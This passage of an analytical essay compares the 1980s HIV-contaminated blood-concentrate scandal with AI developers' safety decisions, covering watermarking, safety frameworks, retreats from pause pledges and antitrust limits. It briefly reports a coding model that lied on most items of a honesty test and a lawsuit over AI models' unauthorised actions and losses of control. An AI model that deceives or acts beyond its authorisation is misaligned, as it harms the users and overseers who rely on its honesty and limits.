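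Private groups may also have to show a loss of their own before they can sue, even when the danger to the public is serious. In November 2026 four nonprofit organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies over their models' unauthorised actions. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that developers investigated thousands of cyberattacks and similar losses of control after the July break-in. It asks for court orders, not compensation. But California's unfair competition law lets private plaintiffs sue only if they have lost money or property because of the conduct, so the four organisations will have to show such a loss. The condition does not apply to the Attorney General.

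## Why firms wait for their rivals

A safeguard that annoys customers harms a company less if every competitor adopts it at the same time, because customers cannot avoid it by switching. Each company may therefore wait for the others. Competition can also speed up adoption if customers prefer the first company to introduce the safeguard.

### A choice between two firms

Suppose that two similar firms can each adopt a safeguard or wait. The safeguard costs a firm $3 million a year. Each adoption is also worth $2 million a year to both firms, because it makes an accident that would discredit the whole industry less likely. If only one firm adopts, customers worth *g* million dollars a year in profit move to it from the other. If customers dislike the safeguard, *g* is negative and they move the other way. The table shows one firm's yearly gain or loss in millions of dollars, compared with both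 firms waiting:

| Customers' reaction | The firm's choice | If its rival waits | If its rival adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| They avoid the safeguard (*g* = −5) | Wait | 0 | +7 |
| | Adopt | −6 | +1 |
| They prefer the safeguard (*g* = 4) | Wait | 0 | −2 |
| | Adopt | +3 | +1 |

When customers avoid the safeguard, each firm does better by waiting, whatever its rival does, so both wait, although each would gain $1 million if both adopted. When customers prefer it, each firm does better by adopting. In general, a firm adopts if *b* + *g* is greater than *c*, where *c* is the cost of the safeguard and *b* is what the firm gains from its own adoption through the industry's better reputation. In this example, both firms adopt once *g* passes $1 million. Harm to outsiders affects the decision only if it also hurts the firm through lawsuits, regulators or lost reputation.

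Firms may also lose customers by differing from their rivals. The first firm to adopt a safeguard might lose customers who find it a nuisance, while the last firm without it might lose customers who have come to expect it. In that case, each firm does best by copying its rivals, and a single outside intervention can lead the whole industry to adopt the safeguard.

An agreement between the firms could help the public if customers avoid the safeguard, because it would let both firms adopt it. But an agreement could harm the public if customers prefer the safeguard and each adoption is worth only $1 million to each firm. Competition would then make both firms adopt, leaving each $1 million worse off than if both had waited, so they would have a reason to agree to delay.

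### The donors Alpha turned away

In August 1982 Dennis Donohue, who ran the FDA's blood products division, asked Cutter to stop making clotting products from the plasma of known gay men. John Hink of Cutter first asked competitors what they would do. He then wrote in a memo that Hyland and Alpha would probably agree, and recommended that Cutter do the same "for political, moral and liability reasons" (Cutter, 1982).

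Donohue met all four companies on 10 December. According to *AIDS and FDA* (Ojala, 1982), Michael Rodell, then at Hyland, said the company intended to ask donors directly whether they belonged to a high-risk group. Donohue wanted Cutter's answer by 17 December. That day Gury (1982), Alpha's vice-president for plasma supply, ordered the company's plasma centres to turn away anyone who had been in Haiti or had ever injected illicit drugs, and any man who had had sex with a man. From 27 December each centre's manager had to sign a certificate for every shipment confirming that the centre had followed the order.

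Alpha announced the policy at the CDC's meeting in Atlanta on 4 January 1983. Blood banks and gay organisations objected that the questions invaded donors' privacy, and nine days later the main blood bank associations declared such questions inappropriate. But within a few months the other plasma companies were questioning donors too. The Institute of Medicine suggested that Alpha may have pushed them into it, because none of them wanted its concentrate to look less safe.

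Alpha certainly used the policy to promote itself. In March, Marshall (1983) told the British specialist Arthur Bloom in *Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome (AIDS)* that the company appeared to be "leading the way". But rivalry is only part of the explanation. Alpha said in its press release that it had acted at the request of the National Hemophilia Foundation. The FDA was also pressing all four companies, and Hyland had stated its intentions a week before Alpha's order.

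The contrast with the blood banks is better evidence that competition mattered, because the banks had heard the same warnings as the companies. Doctors could choose among four companies' concentrates, but hospitals usually took what their local blood bank supplied, so a bank had little to gain by going first. It also had more to lose, because it risked running short if it offended its volunteers, while a company could replace a paid donor.

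### A test the companies agreed to delay

At the Atlanta meeting, the CDC also proposed testing donors' blood for antibodies to the core of the hepatitis B virus. Many people with AIDS had once had hepatitis B, so the antibodies could serve as a rough warning sign. The CDC predicted that the test would catch 90 percent of donors with AIDS, but the Institute of Medicine could find no published data from the time to support that figure. Other studies suggested 25 to 40 percent, which was probably too low because they had tested high-risk groups in which only some people were infected. The meeting ended without agreement. In 1985 the CDC found the antibodies in 62 percent of donors whose blood it had linked to cases of AIDS.

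The core test would have been a partial fix, catching 62 percent of donors with HIV. It would have excluded about 15 percent of all plasma donors, so companies would have had to test about 18 percent more people to collect the same amount. If one donor in 10,000 had HIV, the test would have cut the share of 20,000-donor pools containing the virus from 86 to about 59 percent. For 2,000-donor pools, the share would have fallen from 18 to about 9 percent. The lowest price estimate was $2.50 a test.

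Donohue recommended the test for plasma at an FDA meeting in December 1983. Rodell, by then at Armour, proposed that a task force study the details for three months. Ojala (1983), in *FDA/NIH Non-Specific Testing Meeting*, told his colleagues at Cutter that all the fractionators had agreed on this proposal the evening before as "a delaying tactic", although they generally expected the test to become compulsory. Cutter, without telling the others, had already begun testing at its own centres. Ojala recommended expanding this as fast as possible, because combining tested plasma with heat treatment could give Cutter "a potent marketing advantage".

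Cutter had therefore agreed with its rivals to wait while preparing to start testing before them. It evidently expected doctors to prefer tested plasma, so each company had a reason to hurry unless they all agreed to delay. In March 1984 most of the task force opposed the test. Some of their objections were sound, because the test would have excluded many harmless donors, including some whose plasma contained useful antibodies against hepatitis B. But the companies had decided to delay before the task force studied anything.

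The delay probably caused few infections among regular users of concentrate, because over 95 percent of the heaviest users already had HIV by the start of 1984. Starting the test in January 1983 could have prevented more infections, although over 80 percent of the heaviest users already had HIV by then. The Institute of Medicine judged that requiring both the test and direct questions would have been reasonable at that time.

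Stanford University's blood bank began screening donations without waiting for other blood banks. From July 1983 to June 1985, it checked 33,831 donations with a different indirect test, which measured the balance of two kinds of white blood cell. It discarded 586 donations, of which about 11 later tested positive for HIV. Each donation usually went to three patients, so the test may have protected about 33 people. At the $12 per test that Ojala reported, screening cost about $12,000 per person protected, not counting the discarded blood. Stanford already had the equipment for its research, so other blood banks would have found it harder to start.

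### Antitrust law and the heating recipes

Antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that restrict competition. The Institute of Medicine found that the fractionators told one another little about their heating experiments, partly because of this law and partly because each hoped to gain an advantage. The law also barred the FDA from passing one company's findings to another. The American companies therefore developed their heating methods separately, and Armour chose to heat for 30 hours without seeing its competitors' data.

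The prospect of selling a safer product first also gave companies a reason to do the research. Hyland got its licence ten months before any American competitor. Without that prospect, a company might have left the expense to others, especially since the FDA was doing little to encourage the research.

Fear of antitrust law is a less convincing explanation for the silence, and the Institute got most of its evidence for it from the companies themselves. In 1982 the same companies compared their plans for excluding donors and discussed a joint education programme, and in 1983 they met privately to delay a test, so the law evidently did not stop them from talking. Antitrust law is meant to prevent agreements like the one of 1983. In 1969, for example, the Justice Department sued American car manufacturers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled the same year.

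The Institute of Medicine proposed that whenever one fractionator tightened its screening, the others should consider why they should not do the same. Having to publish their reasons would put pressure on the slower companies without requiring competitors to agree on anything.

### OpenAI's text watermark

A language model writes by choosing each word from several plausible candidates, partly at random. A text watermark replaces this randomness with a number calculated from a secret key and the preceding few words. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices match it. The check is more reliable for longer texts.

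OpenAI had debated a tool for detecting ChatGPT's text for about two years, and the tool had been ready for about one, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector* (2024), which summarised a Wall Street Journal report. Willison (2024) quoted the Journal's account of two surveys OpenAI ran in April 2023. People worldwide supported a detection tool by four to one. But nearly 30 percent of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival did not, and 69 percent expected false accusations.

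The second survey asked users directly about the first adopter's problem. It probably exaggerated the danger to OpenAI, because people don't always do what they say in surveys, and they can use ChatGPT less without leaving. Still, a company that loses even a small part of its business this way gains nothing from people who like the idea of detection but aren't its customers.

OpenAI gave other reasons in *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). OpenAI said that the watermark was highly accurate and survived paraphrasing, but that anyone could remove it by translating the text or having another model reword it. The company also said that the watermark might stigmatise people who used AI to help them write in a second language. Even a low error rate produces many errors across a large volume of text. If the check wrongly flagged one human-written essay in a thousand,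 it would lead to 1,000 false accusations for every million such essays.

These objections were reasonable, and the first points to a difference from heat treatment. A heated vial protected the patient who used it, whatever other companies sold, but a student who wants to cheat can avoid a watermark by switching to a chatbot without one. Willison concluded that watermarking was both ineffective and a competitive disadvantage. When rivals don't watermark, a company that does is at a greater disadvantage and its watermark achieves less, so a rule that covers every company is more useful for watermarking than it was for concentrate.

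### What the European rule changed

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required developers to make AI-generated text detectable unless it is very short, according to ACS's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*. Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks* reported that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

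In August Anthropic announced that its future models would watermark their text. In *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the company said it was doing this to comply with the act and that other major developers had signed the same code of practice. The watermark uses a version of a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. It has a negligible effect on speed and none on price. Anthropic is applying the watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it to one region.

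OpenAI followed in October with *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026). The watermark covers ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex only in the EU, but API customers anywhere can opt in (Abu-Fadel, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, 2026). OpenAI's tests showed that editing can weaken the watermark (Southern, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, 2026).

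ChatGPT therefore got a text watermark about three years after OpenAI first had one ready. The technical weakness remained, but the law had changed. OpenAI had been quicker with other media. Its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes adopting Google's watermark for images in May and for audio in July, but says that OpenAI extended the work to text "to comply with the EU AI Act".

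OpenAI's decision to keep the watermark out of ChatGPT elsewhere is consistent with a fear of losing users, although the company also says the technology is still immature. Anthropic's worldwide approach will test whether that fear is justified. If few American customers leave Claude for an unmarked ChatGPT, the 2023 survey was a poor guide to how users would behave.

### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

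Many developers have published safety frameworks, their own rules for measuring a model's dangerous abilities and deciding what safeguards it needs. The evaluation group METR counted twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set conditions for halting a model's release, and eight for halting its development.

Some frameworks also allow for rivals that do less. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all did so, on different terms:

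| Developer | When it might do less | What it promised in that case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards | To announce the change, judge that it adds little to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic | A rival reaches a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world | To acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
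| Google DeepMind | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | Nothing specific |

A reasonable argument for such clauses is that one company's filter prevents little harm if someone planning an attack can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model. But this is true only if the rival's model is equally capable and easy to use. The argument also fails for a model that might do something dangerous on its own, because a second such model adds to the danger whatever the first one does.

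OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival is the most valuable of these conditions. Without it, two companies could take turns citing each other as a reason to weaken their safeguards. Google DeepMind's wording does not rule this out.

Developers sometimes adopt safeguards before their rivals do. Anthropic began using its biological classifiers in May 2025, before it had made them cheap to run. Two months later, OpenAI released an agent with strengthened biological safeguards. Both companies were following their written safety frameworks, so these commitments had some effect even though no law required the measures.

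### The retreats of 2026

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, published a new edition of its safety index. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached certain danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. Several of the seven reviewers share the institute's worries about advanced AI, so another panel might have graded more generously, but anyone can check whether the commitments were weakened by comparing the old and new versions.

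Anthropic's reasons are the best documented. It dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a group that tracks such promises. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *Time* that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, said it had created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result.

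Kaplan was describing the first adopter's problem. Karnofsky's reason would apply even to a company with no rivals, because any developer that must stop work when it finds a danger has a motive not to find it. Dropping the commitment makes it easier for the company to measure danger honestly, but it also means that a bad result no longer obliges the company to stop. Letting outsiders do the measuring would reduce the pressure to overlook a danger while keeping the commitment.

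In the other cases Gallagher describes, the companies disputed what their commitments covered. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "High" rating for cybersecurity, without all the safeguards its framework appeared to require. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and the safeguards were meant for models that could also work on their own for long periods. In August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a certain test, and a week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply to a coding model. Competition may explain why these companies wanted exceptions, but neither gave it as a reason.

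Anthropic also wrote a separate framework to satisfy California's SB 53. Gallagher found that it was much thinner than the voluntary policy and attached no binding safeguards to its risk levels. One would expect this, because the law enforces whatever a company chooses to promise, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

If the main developers all promised to pause under the same conditions, none would fall behind by keeping its word. But an agreement among competitors to hold back their products may be illegal. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders formed such an agreement by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's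 chief executive, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

The subscribers will need more than similar public statements to prove an agreement, because companies can legally reach the same opinion independently and ask the government for a law together. If the subscribers do prove an agreement, a good motive may not excuse it. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the society's argument that price competition would lead to unsafe work.

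Amodei and Altman may both be right, but about different kinds of cooperation. Developers already share some safety methods without needing a waiver. For example, Anthropic has published the design of its classifiers and uses Google DeepMind's approach to watermarking. An agreement on when to train or release a stronger model is legally much riskier, because it limits what customers can buy.

In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). The fractionators' conduct supports that view, because a broad exemption for safety talks might have protected their agreement to delay the core test. Regulators could instead tell companies that they may exchange test results and warnings but may not agree to hold back a safeguard. The Justice Department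 already has a procedure for telling companies whether it would challenge a particular plan. Its answer would not stop customers from suing, though, so guidance alone may not give developers enough confidence to agree on a slower pace.

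## What ended the use of unheated concentrate, and what came later

Unheated concentrate disappeared from most rich countries during 1985, but the trials, settlements and inquiries went on for another forty years. It is easy to treat all of this as one reaction to a scandal, but the people involved were doing three different things:

- **Stopping:** taking unheated concentrate away from patients.
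- **Compensating and punishing:** paying victims and penalising the people or companies responsible.
- **Reforming:** changing the organisations and rules that govern blood.

Nothing that a court or an inquiry did in 1992 or 2007 can have protected a patient in 1985.

### How long each country took

Krever (1997), in *International Responses to the Risk of HIV in the Blood Supply*, described how seven other countries dealt with the danger. This table counts from October 1984, when the CDC reported that heat inactivates HIV:

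| Country | What ended the use of unheated concentrate | Date | Months after October 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | The national manufacturer began heating all its Factor VIII | February 1985 | 4 |
| United States | Manufacturers withdrew it under pressure from the FDA | June 1985 | 8 |
| Canada | The Red Cross withdrew it, after the regulator's directive | July 1985 | 9 |
| France | National health insurance stopped paying for it | October 1985 | 12 |
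| Germany | Manufacturers supplied only heated Factor VIII | October 1985 | 12 |
| Japan | Green Cross, a leading manufacturer, recalled it | 1988 | At least 39 |

Most American doctors had switched to heated concentrate by the spring of 1985, before the FDA put pressure on the manufacturers. They had the published results and the National Hemophilia Foundation's advice of October 1984, which came so close together that nobody can separate their effects. Four companies were also competing to sell them the heated product. French doctors began asking for it at about the same time, but a single organisation controlled imports and let only a few patients have it. Publishing the evidence therefore changed treatment quickly only where doctors could order heated concentrate.

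Australia moved fastest. In October 1984 the research director of its manufacturer, Commonwealth Serum Laboratories, visited the CDC and arranged for the Australian product to be included in the heating experiments. In early November a government committee asked the company to heat its concentrate for 72 hours at 60 °C, including the stock it already held. The company also took back and heated unused vials where it could. Heating existing stock largely avoided a write-off. Some patients, however, were still using unheated concentrate in early 1985.

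Heated concentrate had been on sale in Germany since 1981, but most doctors there did not use it until 1983 or 1984. In December 1984 the federal regulator issued new rules for Factor VIII that did not require manufacturers to inactivate viruses, though manufacturers had repeatedly asked it to. Companies that already heated their product presumably stood to gain from such a requirement. Only the individual German states, not the federal regulator, could order a recall. A parliamentary committee concluded in 1994 that Germany could have required heated concentrate from 1983, after a transition period.

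Japan approved heated concentrate in the summer of 1985 but did not order anyone to withdraw the unheated kind. Green Cross told the health ministry that it had recalled its unheated Factor VIII by October 1985 and its unheated Factor IX by May 1986. Inspectors who visited in 1996 found that the company had kept distributing unheated concentrate until December 1986 and had not recalled it until 1988. Green Cross replied that it could not make enough of the heated product and that the ministry had never asked for a recall.

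### How France used up its stock

The National Blood Transfusion Centre in Paris was a non-profit body that ran France's largest fractionation plant and, from 1982, controlled all imports of blood products. The government set prices, and national health insurance paid them. Michel Garretta became the centre's director general in October 1984, and Jean-Pierre Allain was his deputy and head of research. Krever's account of what they did draws heavily on the judgments of the courts that convicted them.

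The centre could have had heated concentrate much earlier. Travenol, Hyland's parent company, offered to sell it some in May 1983 and again a year later, but the centre bought only small quantities. In August 1984 the blood centre in Lille proposed working together on a heating process. Garretta did not take up the offer, and by December Lille was making heated Factor VIII on its own. The Paris centre had meanwhile been negotiating for technology from Immuno, an Austrian company, and did not reach an agreement until January 1985.

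Garretta distrusted American concentrate because the donors were paid, which was a good reason to avoid the unheated product but a poor reason to refuse heated concentrate. Allain testified that the centre also wanted to show the health ministry that France could manage without imports. In January 1985 Garretta and senior officials decided that importing heated concentrate on a large scale would be too expensive.

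By then Allain had strong evidence that heating worked. He had studied 405 patients between September 1983 and March 1984, and 45 percent of them had HIV. None of the 18 who had used only Travenol's heated concentrate did. If those 18 had run the same risk as the others, the chance that all of them would avoid infection was about one in 47,000. They may have had less exposure to the virus, which would make the result less striking, but the finding still deserved a quick response. Garretta learned of it in the autumn of 1984.

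In late 1984 two Paris doctors tested 2,000 blood donors and found HIV antibodies in about six per 1,000. In March 1985 Jean-Baptiste Brunet, a government epidemiologist, warned that if these donors were typical of Paris, every product made from Parisian pools was probably contaminated. By the centre's own figures, two or three donors per 1,000 were infected and each pool combined blood from 4,000 to 5,000 donors. At two per 1,000, a pool of 5,000 had about a one in 22,000 chance of being uncontaminated.

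Garretta accepted the case for heating after a conference in Atlanta in April 1985, and brought forward the first deliveries from December to the summer. But according to an internal memo, his plan assumed that "the entire inventory of infectious products will be distributed" first. On 7 May he warned Robert Netter, who ran the national health laboratory, that a three-month delay would probably kill five to ten people with haemophilia.

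On 29 May the centre's managers heard that "all our lots are contaminated". They discussed a complete recall, which would have caused serious financial problems, and replacing the stock with imports. Garretta argued against any recall and said the authorities could prohibit distribution if they wanted to. The next day a group of experts sent the health minister a report that also left the decision to the authorities. The draft had included figures on the extent of the contamination, but the final version did not.

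Jacques Roux, the director general of health, later testified that he had no legal power to order a recall and that the centre itself should have withdrawn the product. The trial court found that he had the authority and the duty to intervene. Garretta and Roux had each left the decision to the other, much as three Canadian organisations had done with a contaminated batch that January.

In June Garretta ordered that unheated concentrates should remain standard "as long as they are in stock", except for patients known to be free of HIV. Robert Card had proposed a similar division in Ottawa. In France the division failed because most patients did not learn their test results until the autumn, so uninfected patients who did not know their status would usually receive the contaminated product.

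Several people objected. Helen Lee, who ran the centre's laboratory, estimated that the policy endangered 20 to 50 people a month, and was reprimanded for questioning it in public. In July Bernard Boneu, a doctor in Toulouse, called for an immediate halt, even if France had to import heated concentrate for a month or two. The trial court later found no evidence that any foreign company had refused to supply France because of a shortage.

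### What the end of reimbursement achieved

In July 1985 the government ordered health insurers to stop paying for unheated concentrate from 1 October. On 2 October Roux told the local blood centres to return whatever they had left.

Ending payment was a powerful way to stop the product, because nobody had to inspect each centre or prove that it had broken a rule. But the date gave the Paris centre time to use up its stock. In May, the French haemophilia association had agreed to the 1 October date at a meeting where Allain did not mention the contamination. The centre had distributed most of its unheated concentrate by 5 August and continued until 15 September. The order therefore formally ended a policy that was already coming to an end, although the appeal court found that some local centres received unheated concentrate after the deadline. If the order had taken effect in June, with imports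 to fill the gap, it could have prevented infections.

Oncology NEWS International's *Securing the International Blood Supply Against HIV* estimates that seven months of government delay infected 1,500 French haemophilia patients. That can't be right, because Krever put the total for the whole epidemic at just over 1,250, and many of them already had HIV by early 1985.

Garretta's letters allow a better estimate. He thought that half of France's 4,000 haemophilia patients had HIV and that infections were rising by 10 to 20 percent a year. That implies 200 to 400 new infections a year, or 50 to 100 in three months. French officials believed that a tenth of infected people developed AIDS within five years, which would give the five to ten deaths he predicted. At the same rate of infection, a seven-month delay would have infected about 120 to 230 people. The true figure is probably lower, because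 Garretta's estimate of 2,000 existing infections was too high. But he underestimated the deaths, because most people with HIV eventually developed AIDS before effective treatment existed.

### The prosecutions

French patients began filing criminal complaints in 1988. The case became a national scandal in April 1991, when Anne-Marie Casteret, a doctor and journalist, revealed that the centre had knowingly sold contaminated concentrate. Garretta resigned, and that October he and three others faced charges. Prosecutors in Japan and Canada later brought cases too:

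| Defendants | Charge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Garretta | Fraud over the quality of goods | Four years in prison |
| Allain | Fraud over the quality of goods | Four years, two of them suspended |
| Roux | Failing to help people in danger | Four years suspended, reduced to three on appeal |
| Netter | Failing to help people in danger | Acquittal, then one year suspended on appeal |
| Three former French ministers | Manslaughter | Two acquittals and one conviction without a penalty, 1999 |
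| Three Green Cross executives | Professional negligence | Prison sentences of 16 months to two years, 2000 |
| Takeshi Abe, a Japanese government adviser | Professional negligence | Acquittal, 2001 |
| Akihito Matsumura, a Japanese health official | Professional negligence | One year suspended, 2001 |
| Armour and four individuals, in Canada | Criminal negligence and common nuisance | Acquittal, 2007 |

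The first French trial concerned the old stock of unheated concentrate. The court convicted Garretta and Allain of deceiving patients about what they were buying, and dismissed a separate manslaughter charge against Garretta. Fraud was easier to prove than manslaughter because the prosecution had to show that the two men knew the concentrate was contaminated and concealed this, but not which vial had infected which patient. The centre's own memos provided much of the evidence.

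Allain's conviction was the most controversial. In January 1985 he had urged Garretta in writing to conclude the deal for heating technology, and Lee testified that Allain had argued violently with the management. More than 30 Nobel prize winners wrote to the French president on his behalf. The court treated him as a subordinate and suspended half his sentence, but found that he had publicly supported the policy while patients trusted him as an expert. That distinction was reasonable, because his private objections did not help the patients who relied on his public statements.

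The later French cases mainly concerned the delay in testing donors. In 1985, officials held up approval of a test made by the American company Abbott so that the Pasteur Institute's test could secure at least 35 percent of the French market. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Verdict in French AIDS Trial Leaves Many Outraged*, investigators found that faster action on testing could have saved 350 lives. The court acquitted Laurent Fabius, the former prime minister, finding that he had sped up decisions, and Georgina Dufoix, the former social affairs minister. The Independent reported that the court convicted Edmond Hervé, the former health minister, but imposed no penalty.

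*French Supreme Court Ends Tainted Blood Saga* (Casassus, 2003) reports that France's highest court then ended a case against 30 officials, doctors and political aides. The court found no proof that they meant to harm anyone or even knew that the blood was contaminated.

Japanese courts punished delay in using heated concentrate once it was approved, but not delay in approving it. They convicted the Green Cross executives and Matsumura over a patient with liver disease who received unheated concentrate in April 1986, when the company had a heated version. They acquitted Matsumura and Abe over a haemophilia patient treated in the spring of 1985, before Japan had approved any heated product.

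The Canadian trial concerned three batches of heated concentrate that Armour made in 1986. Armour, its vice-president Michael Rodell, Roger Perrault of the Red Cross and two regulators were charged with negligence. To convict them, the prosecution had to prove "wanton and reckless disregard" for other people's lives. Benotto found no such disregard and wrote that acquitting the defendants merely because of reasonable doubt would "damn with faint praise". The ruling did not address the Red Cross's decision to use up unheated stock in 1985. The Red Cross had pleaded guilty in 2005 to distributing contaminated blood products. It paid a fine of $5,000, the legal maximum, and gave $1.5 million for research and scholarships.

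### What victims received

German victims got money first because they did not have to prove negligence. From the end of 1987, the manufacturers' insurers paid people with HIV for lost income and extra costs. When a patient had used several companies' products, the insurer of the company that had supplied the most since 1979 paid the whole amount. Under that rule, no one had to identify which vial had infected the patient, though one company could end up paying for another's mistake.

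In France, the first payments in 1989 ranged from 30,000 to 170,000 francs. Casteret's articles gave the government a strong reason to offer more, and in December 1991 parliament created a fund that paid adults up to 2 million francs. Patients could accept this money and still sue.

American patients waited longer for a settlement. In 1996 the four manufacturers offered $100,000 to each infected person without admitting liability. Oncology NEWS International reported that many patients considered this an insult, because a Japanese settlement that March had given each plaintiff about $405,000 and a monthly allowance. Clinical Trials Arena (2024) puts the final American settlement of 1997 at $660 million for more than 6,000 people, or at most $110,000 each. The total was about five times what Posner had guessed the companies would lose in separate trials, but less than 3 percent of the $25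 billion he had feared they would lose in a class action. In 1998 Congress authorised a further $100,000 for each patient from public funds.

Britain made some payments from the late 1980s but did not offer full compensation until after its public inquiry. The UK Government's *Full Government Response to the Infected Blood Inquiry's May 2024 Report* (2025) describes a scheme with a budget of £11.8 billion. It pays standard rates for injury, social harm, loss of autonomy, care and lost earnings, so most applicants don't need an individual assessment. Partners, parents, children, siblings and unpaid carers can also claim. By 6 May 2025 the scheme had made 106 payments, averaging about £911,000. They totalled £96.6 million, less than 1 percent of the budget.

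In July 2025 the Infected Blood Inquiry said in a further report that the slow and secretive handling of the compensation scheme had harmed victims again. It recommended letting people apply instead of making them wait for an invitation. The government aimed to pay most infected people by the end of 2027 and most of their relatives by the end of 2029. Even if it met those targets, many claimants would still be waiting in December 2026, more than forty years after the infections.

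### New organisations and powers

Canada made the most visible change. Krever's report came out in November 1997, and the following September two new organisations, Canadian Blood Services and Héma-Québec, took over the blood supply from the Red Cross. Canadian Blood Services also absorbed the agency that had controlled the funding. Under the old arrangement, the Red Cross had spent a year waiting to hear who would pay for its leftover concentrate. Canadian Blood Services still depends on money from the provinces, but its managers can now decide themselves to write off stock.

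In 1995 the Institute of Medicine proposed a federal Blood Safety Director and a council that would include patients as well as officials and manufacturers. It also wanted the government to decide in advance how to handle a crisis. For example, whenever a new treatment made a product safer, manufacturers would have to withdraw untreated stock as quickly as possible. If immediate withdrawal would harm patients, manufacturers could withdraw the stock in stages, with the regulator giving clear instructions and checking that companies followed them. Such a rule would have prevented much of the Canadian delay. Within two years the US health department had named a Blood Safety Director and set up an advisory committee.

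France created a national blood agency in 1992, and in 1994 Germany moved the licensing of blood products to a specialist institute. The German parliamentary committee also wanted federal authorities to have the power to order recalls and to set a required level of virus inactivation. The Canadian regulator had failed to publish such a standard in 1984.

The British inquiry of 2024 covered concealment as well as infection, and Clinical Trials Arena quotes its conclusion that the government had hidden the truth "to save face and to save expense". The UK Government rejected none of the inquiry's recommendations. Counting each part of a recommendation separately, it accepted 23 in full and 25 only "in principle", and said that some would depend on later spending decisions. Accepting a recommendation in principle requires no spending, so the number accepted is a poor guide to how much will change.

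### Whether lawsuits and inquiries forced the change

In every country in the table except Japan, patients had stopped receiving new supplies of unheated concentrate before the first large payments began at the end of 1987. The French convictions came seven years after the product was gone, the American settlement twelve years after, and the British inquiry's report nearly forty years after, so none of these can have ended its use.

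Fear of future lawsuits could still have influenced people at the time. In 1982 a Cutter manager had given liability as one reason to exclude high-risk donors. But on 19 June 1985 Garretta asked the directors of local blood centres to consider adapting their liability insurance "to the increased risks". He evidently expected claims, but he turned to insurance instead of removing the danger, and the centre went on distributing its stock for another three months.

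Germany provides a broader test, because strict liability for medicines, including concentrate, had applied there since 1978. Behringwerke fits the theory that strict liability encourages safer products. It began work on heating in 1977, after parliament had passed the law, and became the first company to sell heated concentrate. But some companies went on selling unheated concentrate in Germany until 1985, which does not fit the theory. The payouts may have been too small to change their behaviour. Krever reports that insurers had paid about DM 100 million to some 1,200 applicants by December 1988, an average of about DM 83,000, and that no award could exceed DM 500,000.

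### Evidence of an effect on later conduct

Trials and inquiries may have made people more careful afterwards. Asia Catalyst's *AIDS Blood Scandals* (2007) argues that investigation, compensation and regulation reinforce one another, and points out that there had been no new blood scandal in the United States, Japan, France or Canada since the 1990s. The lack of new scandals is weak evidence, because blood would have become safer even without the inquiries. Over the same period, manufacturers got better at killing viruses, laboratories developed better tests, and many patients switched to clotting factor not made from human blood. Some scandals also take years to emerge, as the French one did.

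Later decisions about Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder, are more informative because officials acted before anyone had shown that blood could transmit it. In October 1996, a year after the Institute of Medicine's report, an FDA advisory panel voted unanimously to withdraw products made from the blood of donors who developed the disease. Oncology NEWS International called this the first such decision based on theory instead of conclusive evidence. In 1983, the FDA's advisers had declined to require automatic withdrawals even for donors with AIDS.

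The precautionary withdrawals contributed to shortages of plasma products. In 1998 the American government ended them for the ordinary form of the disease but kept them for the variant linked to infected beef. That year Britain decided to stop making medicines from British plasma because of the variant, although doctors had not yet found anyone who had caught it from blood. Britain's infected blood inquiry began two decades later, so officials had evidently learned from experience without an inquiry.

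Other cases show little effect. German prosecutors charged the director and four employees of the company UB Plasma with selling, between 1987 and October 1993, products that it had not tested properly for HIV. The insurers' payments, made in the year that period began, evidently did not deter this company. In 2003 Luc Montagnier, who led the French team that first isolated HIV, told Casassus that the authorities had drawn no lessons from the French case and "never react until there is a catastrophe".

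The American response to West Nile virus suggests that this was too pessimistic, at least outside France. In 2002 investigators found that transfusions had given the virus to 23 people, and by July 2003 blood banks across the country were testing for it. Screening for HIV had begun nearly three years after the first reports of AIDS in people with haemophilia. Part of the reason for the difference is technical, since scientists already knew the West Nile virus and had a testing method to adapt, whereas nobody had yet isolated HIV in 1982. But blood banks and regulators in 2002 also considered 23 cases enough reason to test every donation.

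## Who can make an AI developer act

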